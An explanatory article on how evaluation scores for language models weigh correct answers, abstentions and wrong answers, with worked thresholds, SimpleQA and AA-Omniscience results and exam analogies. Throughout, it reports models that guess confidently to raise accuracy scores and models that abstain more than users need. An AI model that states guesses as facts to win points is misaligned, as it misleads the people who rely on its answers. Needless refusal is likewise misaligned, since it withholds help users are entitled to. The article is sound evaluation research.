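# Can one scoring rule capture the value of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers?

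## What a score for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers fixes

A language model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Researchers test models on hundreds or thousands of such questions, and to give each model a single score, they must assign points to each kind of reply. Most people agree that a correct answer should score higher than an abstention, and an abstention higher than a wrong answer. But this order doesn't determine how large the gaps between the scores should be, and people who use the answers differently need different gaps.

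Suppose two people ask the same model how much weight a building's goods lift can carry. A porter wants to know which trolley to fetch. He will read the limit on a plate inside the lift before he loads anything, so a wrong answer would mean a short walk back. A planner at a removal firm will rely on the answer to send a crew with a concert piano, and nobody in the crew will look at the plate. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, the porter should want to hear it, but the planner would be better off with "I don't know".

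In a made-up example, a correct answer is worth 1 to both the porter and the planner, and no answer is worth 0. A wrong answer is worth −0.1 to the porter and −19 to the planner. The 70% answer is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.67 to the porter and 0.7 − 0.3 × 19 = −5 to the planner.

Those numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for the person who relies on the answer. A score is the number of points that an evaluation gives to an outcome. An evaluator can choose the scores freely but can't choose the utilities. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write u for the utility of a response and s for its score, and they ask for an s that approximates u. They explain that this is hard because utility depends on the context. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up lift capacity,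 and some wrong capacities do more harm than others.

The phrase "scoring rule" has two meanings. It can mean a table of points for outcomes, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In statistics it more often means a function that scores a stated probability. For example, a forecaster who gives probability q to an event might receive 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. This rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the highest expected score by stating q = p. Under a table of points, a model's decision to answer shows only that its estimated chance of being right is above a cut-off that depends on the table.

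### One free number

Write C for the points of a correct answer, A for those of an abstention and W for those of a wrong answer, with C above W. A test-taker whose best answer has probability p of being correct can expect pC + (1 − p)W from answering, and gets A for certain from abstaining. Answering has the higher expected score when

p > (A − W) / (C − W).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t, and the three numbers in the table affect the decision only through t. Adding 10 to every entry leaves both differences unchanged, and doubling every entry doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so neither change affects t. This means the evaluator can choose the zero and the size of the unit freely, and once those are set, only one number is left that affects behaviour. For example, the best behaviour is the same for a table of 1, 0 and −1 as for a table of 30, 20 and 10, because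 both have a threshold of 0.5.

This argument assumes that the test-taker wants to maximize the expected score and that every question uses the same table. A student who needs 60 points to pass may sensibly guess even when abstaining has the higher expected score. Doubling the points on half of the questions doesn't change the best decision on any question, but it gives those questions twice as much weight in the total.

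Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, evaluators write the same rule in two ways. On the reward scale a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t. On the penalty scale a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. Putting the second table into the formula gives t = (0 + L)/(1 + L), or

t = L / (1 + L), and the other way round, L = t / (1 − t).

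To get from the reward scale to the penalty scale, subtract t from every entry and divide by 1 − t. The correct answer stays at 1, the abstention falls to 0 and the wrong answer lands on −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Kalai and colleagues describe the two as strategically equivalent and ran their own experiment at these four settings:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Reward scale (correct / abstain / wrong) | Penalty scale (correct / abstain / wrong) |
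|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 / −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 1 / 0 / −3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 / 0.9 / 0 | 1 / 0 / −9 |

They preferred the reward scale for instructing models because its rule is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On the penalty scale, a model that always abstains scores 0, so a negative average is worse than never answering. The penalty L grows very quickly as the threshold approaches 1, rising from 9 at a threshold of 0.9 to 99 at 0.99.

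The same formula converts a user's utilities into a threshold. The porter's loss of 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.09, and the planner's loss of 19 gives 0.95. A score leads the model to make decisions that suit a user when the score's threshold equals the user's, whatever the units. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer both users at 70% confidence, which suits the porter but not the planner.

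Kalai and colleagues credit error penalties to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* concerned machines that recognise patterns. Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts its most likely reading of a pattern if that reading is probable enough, and otherwise rejects the pattern. This is the same rule as the one derived above, with "reject" in place of "I don't know". Raising the required probability reduces errors but increases rejections, which is the tradeoff in Chow's title.

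### What the ranking leaves open

Ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers means that C > A > W, or equivalently that the threshold t lies strictly between 0 and 1. Any such t respects the ranking, including t = 0.01, which rewards answers that are 98% likely to be wrong, and t = 0.99, which punishes answers that are 98% likely to be right. The porter and the planner can therefore both accept the ranking without agreeing on anything that would help to grade a model.

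Accuracy, the most common measure, doesn't even satisfy the ranking. It is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention and a wrong answer both score 0 and the threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. In their proof, the list of possible answers is finite and at least one is right, so at least one must have a probability above zero of being right. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores 0. A model with no idea of someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random day of the year. With L = 1, the same guess would lose almost a full point on average.

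Real models show what the tie can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models without telling them how errors would count:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by 4.6 points and ignores its 56 extra wrong answers per hundred questions. A small penalty for wrong answers would reverse this ranking. The two models tie when 0.160 − 0.208L equals 0.206 − 0.768L, so L ≈ 0.08, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.076. Even the porter, who barely minds an error, has a higher threshold than that. These two models are an easy case because their error rates are so far apart. A pair with closer error rates could swap places at a threshold of 0.4 or 0.8, and then the ranking alone would not show which was better.

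### The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives its own ranking under the heading "Express uncertainty" in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The heading dates from the first version, of May 2024, whose default behaviours thezvi listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) separates answers by how confidently the model states them, which gives five steps: "confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer".

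The document gives examples of every step. Some involve a request for the MD5 hash of a word, which is a string of characters that a program computes from the word. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model may well remember it. Stating it without a hedge is fine, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. Nobody would expect a model to remember the hash of "gremlin", so the good reply is "I'm not sure", with advice to use a proper tool. Giving a wrong hash with a hedge is a violation, and OpenAI marks giving it without one as worse. Abstentions are also graded differently from one another. On a hard mathematics problem, reporting failure after several attempts is a minor issue, while "This question is too hard for me" is a violation.

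With five outcomes, fixing the top score at 1 and the bottom at 0 leaves three scores to choose, compared with one when there are three outcomes. Those three scores determine both the cut-off for answering and whether hedging is ever the best choice. Suppose a flat correct answer scores 1, a hedged correct answer 0.9, an abstention 0.5, a hedged wrong answer 0.3 and a flat wrong answer 0. A test-taker then does best to abstain when the probability of being correct is below one third, hedge between one third and three quarters, and answer flatly above that. If the scores are instead 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, hedging is never the best choice, because abstaining beats it below 0.5 and a flat answer beats it above 0.5. A score can therefore follow OpenAI's ranking exactly and still discourage hedging.

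Kalai and colleagues, citing the version of December 2025, reduce the five steps to three and object that OpenAI "specifies only a vague ranking" while utility is subjective and depends on context. (Three of the four are or were OpenAI employees.) The objection is right if the ranking is meant as a basis for scoring, since a ranking provides no numbers to average. It is less fair to the Model Spec as guidance. The same section says that the consequences of a wrong answer can range from minor embarrassment to serious physical harm, depending on the context, and that riskier situations call for more caution. OpenAI has good reason not to give a single number in a document that covers both the porter and the planner. But an evaluator still has to pick one, and a score that doesn't fit the use can rank an overconfident or overcautious model first. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the score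 alongside the question.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 version mainly added principles for users under 18, and the 18 August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the whole text around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now "be transparent about what they know and do not know". The release note for that update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), says that OpenAI retired most detailed style guidance and doesn't mention any change to the ranking of outcomes.

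### Confidence, calibration and coverage

The threshold rule requires a probability that the answer is correct, which the model must supply. A model's confidence is the probability it gives, or acts as if it gives, to its own answer being correct. The second case matters in practice because OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. Even when a model gives no number, its choice to answer or decline indicates something about its confidence.

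A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, explain this with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. A poorly calibrated model can lose points even when it follows the threshold rule perfectly. Suppose L is 3, so the threshold is 0.75, and a model answers with 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. It would gain an average of 0.2 points per question if it were right 80% of the time, but at 60% it loses an average of 0.6.

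Good calibration doesn't prove knowledge, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets everything wrong and reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, while one that gets everything right with 0% confidence has the largest error possible.

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers rather than declines. On SimpleQA, it was 36.8% for GPT-5-mini and 97.4% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered, and o4-mini was right on about 21% of those it answered.

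## How the wrong penalty rewards overconfident or overcautious models

When an evaluation's threshold differs from a user's, a model that serves the user badly can get the highest score. The user's loss depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and how often the model's chance of being right falls between them.

### What a misplaced cut-off costs

In a simple example, a perfectly calibrated model's confidence in its best answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The model answers when its confidence is above a cut-off c and abstains otherwise. The user's own threshold is t, so on the reward scale a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0.

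The model abstains on a share c of the questions, which contributes tc to the average. On the rest, its answers are right as often as its confidence indicates, and adding up those chances from c to 1 gives (1 − c²)/2. The average value per question is therefore

V = (1 − c²)/2 + tc.

This is highest when c equals t, where it comes to (1 + t²)/2. Subtracting V from that maximum gives the loss from any other cut-off:

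loss = (c − t)²/2.

The table gives V for five cut-offs and four thresholds. Both users and evaluations can have thresholds. Accuracy has a threshold of 0, and the net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) has a threshold of 0.5.

| Model's cut-off | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always guesses) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
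| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.275 | 0.545 | 0.905 |
| 1 (never answers) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A user with a threshold of 0.9 does best with a model whose cut-off is also 0.9, which is worth 0.905 to that user. A model with the net score's cut-off is worth 0.08 less, and one that always guesses is worth 0.405 less. Accuracy reverses this order: the model that always guesses scores 0.5, and the user's best model scores only 0.095.

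The opposite mistake, setting the evaluation's threshold too high, rewards caution. Suppose the user's threshold is 0.2 but the evaluation's is 0.9. A model that abstains below 90% confidence then scores 0.905, while the user's ideal model, which abstains only below 20%, scores 0.66. At the user's own threshold, the cautious model is worth only 0.275 and the ideal model 0.52. Even a model that always guesses would be worth 0.5 to this user.

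The loss grows with the square of the gap between the model's cut-off and the user's threshold, so a gap of 0.1 reduces the score by only 0.005, a sixteenth of the loss from a gap of 0.4. Small gaps do little harm because an answer just below the threshold is worth almost as much as an abstention. But a rough penalty may not be good enough for demanding users. With a threshold of 0.9, never answering is already worth 0.9, and even the ideal model adds only 0.005. A cut-off of 0.8 loses exactly that much, which leaves the user no better off than with no model.

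For a user with threshold t, a model that never answers loses (1 − t)²/2, and one that always guesses loses t²/2. A model is therefore worse than never answering if its cut-off is below 2t − 1, and worse than always guessing if its cut-off is above 2t. With the net score's cut-off of 0.5, a model is worse than never answering for users with thresholds above 0.75, and worse than always guessing for users with thresholds below 0.25.

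Real models' confidence isn't evenly spread. If a model is nearly certain of some answers and very unsure of the others, few questions lie between the two thresholds and most penalties lead to the same behaviour. The choice of penalty could therefore matter less as models improve. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that some models get close to 100% on simple factual tests, but that some real questions have no answer a model could determine. On those questions, whether guessing raises the expected score still depends on the penalty.

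### Accuracy and two OpenAI models

Accuracy favours guessing however a model's confidence is distributed. Kalai and colleagues prove in their Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best choice, but the proof holds only when the penalty L is exactly 0. For a random guess at a birthday, abstaining is better if L is above 1/364. But a penalty of 1/364 still encourages any answer with more than a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

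The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show that a small penalty can make a large difference. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA and limited it to questions with a single answer. This makes replies easier to grade but leaves open whether the results apply to long answers. Kalai and colleagues note that people often use accuracy as SimpleQA's headline figure, though its designers did not intend this.

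As noted earlier, o4-mini's lead in accuracy disappears once L passes about 0.08. Kalai and colleagues don't calculate this crossing point themselves, but it follows from their results. The same arithmetic allows a comparison with a program that replies "I don't know" to everything. These are the points per hundred questions on the penalty scale:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstain |
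|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.082 | 0.076 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 5.6 | −17.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

At L = 1, the program that always abstains outscores both models. A model scores higher than that program only if, of the answers it gives, the share that are correct exceeds the threshold. That share was about 43% for GPT-5-mini and 21% for o4-mini, so GPT-5-mini is the best of the three for thresholds between about 0.08 and 0.43. Above 0.43, a user would do better to ignore both models on questions like these.

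An earlier run gave a similar result. OpenAI reported 22% correct and 26% wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini, compared with 24% and 75% for o4-mini. With those figures, the two models score equally at L = 2/49, or about 0.04.

In the first comparison, neither model was told how errors would count. When Kalai and colleagues then told both that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. This suggests that o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

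When GPT-5-mini guessed more often, it gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. That is almost exactly the porter's threshold, so the extra answers made almost no difference to him. Anyone with more at stake was better off when the model abstained.

A similar reversal occurs with stronger models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested factual knowledge across many domains, using an index that subtracts points for wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but lost many index points for wrong answers. Only three models scored above 0. In later results on the same test, listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third on the index with 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus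 5.5 with 48.

### False beliefs and misplaced cut-offs

A model that gives too many wrong answers may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may estimate that chance correctly and answer anyway because its cut-off is too low for the application. For example, a model that keeps answering questions on which it has a 50% chance might estimate the chance at 90% and have a strict cut-off, or estimate it correctly and have a loose one. We can't tell which from its answers alone. This matters because changing the penalty moves the cut-off but doesn't correct the estimate.

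Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence separately from the decision to abstain. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten as multiple choice with four options. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options and calibrated this measure on another 1,000 questions. They then repeated the test with a fifth option for abstaining and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to an L of about 3.3.

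For some users that was too cautious. GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right and 36.3% wrong when it had to answer, and 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong when it could abstain. It gave up 33.7 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid 22.9 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if L is above about 1.5, or equivalently if the threshold is above about 0.6. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would have been better served by a model that always answered. GPT-4o also often answered below 77% confidence and abstained above it, which helps explain why only 69% of its answers were right.

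Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by adding to its internal activity a pattern that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions. With the same prompt, the abstention rate ranged from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimated that 67% of the effect came through changed confidence and 26% through a changed decision rule. So a model can answer much more or less often even when the stated penalty for an error stays the same.

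*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows what correcting a model's beliefs alone can do. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and then judged whether each answer was true. The researchers released an answer only if the probability of "true" exceeded a threshold, which was 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. Their score subtracts t from every entry in the reward scale, so abstaining scores 0.

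With the model's raw probabilities, the filter released answers to 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. The average score was −0.075, worse than releasing no answers, because the model overestimated its chances of being right. The researchers then used 500 other questions to calibrate the probabilities. With the same answers and thresholds, the filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, 23.0% of those answers were wrong, and the average score rose to +0.024.

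After calibration, though, the filter released only two of 2,000 answers at the 0.85 threshold, both correct. Calibration changed the probabilities but not their order, so it couldn't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer that did this better, coverage rose to 30.9% and the average score to +0.042.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also have come from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer and so could mark correct answers wrong. In a review of 150 responses across two datasets, a person assisted by ChatGPT judged that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were correct. The sample wasn't random, so this isn't an estimate of the grader's overall error rate.

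When a model's beliefs are wrong, a penalty that doesn't match the user's utilities can produce better decisions than one that does. Suppose a model's true chance of being right is always 0.2 below its confidence, and the user wants an answer only when that true chance is above 0.5. If the user states a threshold of 0.5, the model will answer at 60% confidence, where it is right only 40% of the time. If the user states 0.7 instead, the model will answer exactly when its true chance is above 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a penalty of about 2.3, although the penalty that matches the user's utilities is 1.

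This correction works only if the gap stays the same. Terven and colleagues applied the calibration they had learned from TriviaQA to a second dataset, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, 63.2% of the released answers were wrong, although fewer than 35% should have been. A penalty chosen to offset overconfidence on one set of questions can therefore fail on another.

The user in the example should also keep grading the model at a threshold of 0.5, even while stating 0.7. Grading at 0.7 would favour a well-calibrated model that abstains when its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.7, where the user wants answers.

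When a test states the penalty for a wrong answer, a bad score can't be explained by the model not knowing the penalty. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, but a model could also score below zero if it judged its chances of being right correctly and failed to apply the stated rule.

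### Choosing the wrong model and building the wrong one

A badly chosen penalty can lead a buyer to pick the wrong model, or developers to build models that suit the wrong score. The buyer's mistake is fairly easy to avoid if the evaluator publishes the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Anyone can then recalculate the ranking with their own penalty, as with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini above.

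Recalculating doesn't help a user if no developer has built the model they need. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. In the idealised example, if a developer sets the cut-off to match an evaluation's threshold e, each user with threshold t loses (e − t)²/2. If every developer follows the same evaluation, those users have no better-suited model to switch to.

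Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a simple method of reducing errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the researchers applied this to four leading models without stating a penalty, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, while the net score rose by 7 to 23 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that improves the net score.

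Whether the method helps depends on L, the user's penalty for a wrong answer. For GPT-5, it reduced correct answers from 49% to 42% and wrong ones from about 44% to 14%, so it raises the score when L is above roughly 0.23. The porter, whose penalty is 0.1, would be better off without it. The planner, whose penalty is 19, would be better off with it, but a model that abstained on every question would serve him better still.

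These results show that accuracy gives developers a reason to reject a useful change, but not that any developer did so. Small-scale training provides more direct evidence. Terven and colleagues trained three models with a reward for correct answers and 0 for both errors and abstentions. On both datasets, at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, all three scored worse on average than they would have by always abstaining, and worse than versions trained with a penalty for errors.

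## The case for one fixed score for everyone

Evaluators have good practical reasons to apply the same penalty for wrong answers to every model, even though a single penalty can't suit every user. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA, argues that a single-number measure can be very useful "even if it is imperfect".

The main benefit of a fixed score is that it lets people compare models. When one model gives more correct answers than another and also more wrong ones, the percentages alone don't show which is better. A fixed penalty settles every such comparison the same way for everyone, so a buyer and a developer can refer to the same ranking. The score also takes very little work to compute, because the evaluator asks each question once, counts the correct and wrong answers, and subtracts the penalty for the wrong ones.

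Announcing the penalty in advance also stops people from choosing it after seeing the results. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) recalculated the SimpleQA scores of eight older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With an error penalty of 1, OpenAI's o1-preview came first, at −5.4 points per hundred questions. With a penalty of 2, it fell to fifth, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet came first, although it had answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly and abstained on 75%. Both penalties are defensible, so each company could have argued for the one that ranked its own model first.

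A fixed penalty can also be quite far from the one that suits a user and still be better than none. In the idealised example from the previous section, where the loss is half the squared gap between the model's cut-off and the user's threshold, a cut-off of 0.2 is better than constant guessing for every user with a threshold above 0.1. If users' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always guesses would lose an average of 1/6 of a point per question. A cut-off of 0.5 would reduce that by three quarters, to 1/24, though it would still serve the planner, whose threshold is 0.95, poorly. Nobody knows how real thresholds are spread, but the best single cut-off in this example is their average, which an evaluator can estimate without knowing every user's threshold.

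### Accuracy and the benchmarks that use it

The fixed rules already in use imply quite different thresholds:

| Rule | Error penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Exam penalty, five options | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| Exam penalty, four options | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | F/(2 − F) | F/2, at most 0.5 |
| Net score and AA-Omniscience index | 1 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is by far the most common score. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues selected ten influential benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. These included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well calibrated each model is, but its main measure is accuracy.

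The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" may fall into the lower band. So even the one benchmark that gives abstention some credit may score it below a partly invented answer.

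Ravikumar found no credit for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks either, including MMLU, a long-standing test of general knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues chose benchmarks for their influence, which makes sense for a study of incentives, but influence changes quickly. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The company Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors, in its general ranking of models. Version 5.0 of that ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on the test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers on it (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*).

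Accuracy is a defensible score when the evaluator wants to measure only what a model knows. If every model guesses whenever it is unsure, differences in willingness to guess don't affect the results. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which reports results on a revised version of SimpleQA, uses a prompt that describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, so a model that abstains is ignoring its instructions. Most benchmark prompts don't include this instruction, and the evaluator can't distinguish a model that knows less from one that guesses less.

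### Net score and the AA-Omniscience index

Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of that model, as a recent source for the net score. They say the score's threshold of 0.5 doesn't suit every use but is arguably better than accuracy's threshold of 0. Under this score, a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is an easy rule to remember. But the reward and penalty are equal by convention and aren't based on any estimate of how much wrong answers harm the people who rely on them.

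*AA-Omniscience* uses the same penalty on 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A grading model sorts the replies into four groups: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). The index is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A partially correct answer is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. It scores zero, the same as an abstention.

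A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues call this a limitation of the index, but add that no model came close to abstaining on everything, as even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Like the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, most of the 36 models were worse than no answer for a user with a threshold of 0.5.

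Alongside the index, Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It's easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, with no abstentions, has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 5% of its answers are wrong. The rate is 0% for a model that never answers. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

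Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) now calls the index a net score. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. With the scores given earlier, that is enough to work out roughly how Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 each handled a hundred questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
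|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) A fixed penalty makes results comparable only while the questions also stay the same. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before.

The general ranking combines accuracy and the hallucination rate differently, in a way that can penalize a correct answer. With Fable 5.1's rounded figures, the two measures contribute 10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32), or about 8.36 points. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model correctly answers one of the ten it had left unanswered. Accuracy rises to 69%, but the hallucination rate also rises, from 22/32 to 22/31, because its denominator counts only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The contribution falls to about 8.35, so the model would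 score higher by abstaining, even if it was certain of the answer. The effect is tiny and depends on the rounding, but no user would want a model to be rewarded for withholding a correct answer.

### The threshold hidden in SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's designers also combined two percentages. The first is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the second is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number. If c is the number of correct answers, m the number attempted and n the number of questions, the two shares are c/n and c/m, and their harmonic mean is

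F = 2 / (n/c + m/c) = 2c / (n + m).

In words, F is twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted.

This formula has no explicit penalty, but it does imply a threshold. Suppose a model is considering one more answer, which has probability p of being right. Attempting it adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. The expected F-score rises when

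(2c + 2p) / (n + m + 1) > 2c / (n + m),

which simplifies to p > c/(n + m), or p > F/2.

In the run described earlier, GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8% of the questions and answered 16.0% of them all correctly. Its F-score was therefore 2 × 16.0 / (100 + 36.8), or about 0.23. At that score, any further answer with more than about a 12% chance of being right would raise the F-score on average. When told that only correct answers would count, the model answered more questions, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Its accuracy rose, while its F-score fell to about 0.22.

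The threshold for answering is half the model's F-score, so better models face higher thresholds. Claude 3 Haiku's F-score of 8.2% gives a threshold of about 4%, while o1-preview's 44.8% gives about 22%. The threshold can't exceed 50%, because the F-score can't exceed 100%. This dependence on the model's score is hard to justify from a user's point of view. A wrong answer about lift capacity does the same damage however much the model knows about television and football, but under the F-score the penalty for that error depends on the model's other answers.

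The SimpleQA researchers acknowledge that the F-score gives a model an incentive to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, a flaw they thank Adam Kalai for pointing out. They prove that such a guess always raises the expected score. The derivation above shows that a weak model has this incentive at much lower confidence, so 50% is only the upper limit on the confidence at which guessing starts to help.

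They describe an alternative without this loophole, a fixed penalty for wrong answers, set at a "somewhat arbitrary" level for a particular use. With a penalty of 9, a model would have to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did. Their main table nevertheless reports the F-score and no penalised score, although even a somewhat arbitrary penalty would have been the same for every model in it.

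### Penalties in exams

Exam boards faced this choice long before there were language models. On a multiple-choice question with k options, one common rule subtracts 1/(k − 1) of a point for a wrong answer. A candidate who picks at random gains a point with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) with probability (k − 1)/k, which averages out at exactly zero. Putting L = 1/(k − 1) into the formula for the threshold gives

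t = 1/k.

With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point and the threshold is 0.2, rising to 1 point and 0.5 with two options. Because the penalty depends only on the number of options, a question about a drug dose can carry the same penalty as one about a medieval king. The penalty is meant to cancel the gain from blind guessing, not to reflect how much harm a mistake would do.

A candidate who can rule out even one of a question's k options has a better than 1/k chance of guessing correctly among the rest. Leaving a question blank therefore never raises a candidate's expected score. David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel made this argument in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) and recommended counting only the correct answers. Real candidates still leave blanks because they dislike risk, underestimate their chances or follow instructions that discourage guessing.

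Candidates with the same knowledge can get very different scores. Suppose two candidates can each narrow 20 five-option questions down to two options. One guesses, gets about 10 right and 10 wrong, and gains about 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points. The other leaves all 20 blank and gains nothing.

Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski studied Chile's removal of the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam in their 2020 paper *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*. Under the old rule, women skipped more questions than men. Removing the penalty reduced that difference and also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates, so the old scores had partly reflected willingness to guess.

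In the United States, the College Board used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong multiple-choice answer on the SAT, its university admissions test. It dropped the deduction in the test's 2016 redesign, to encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

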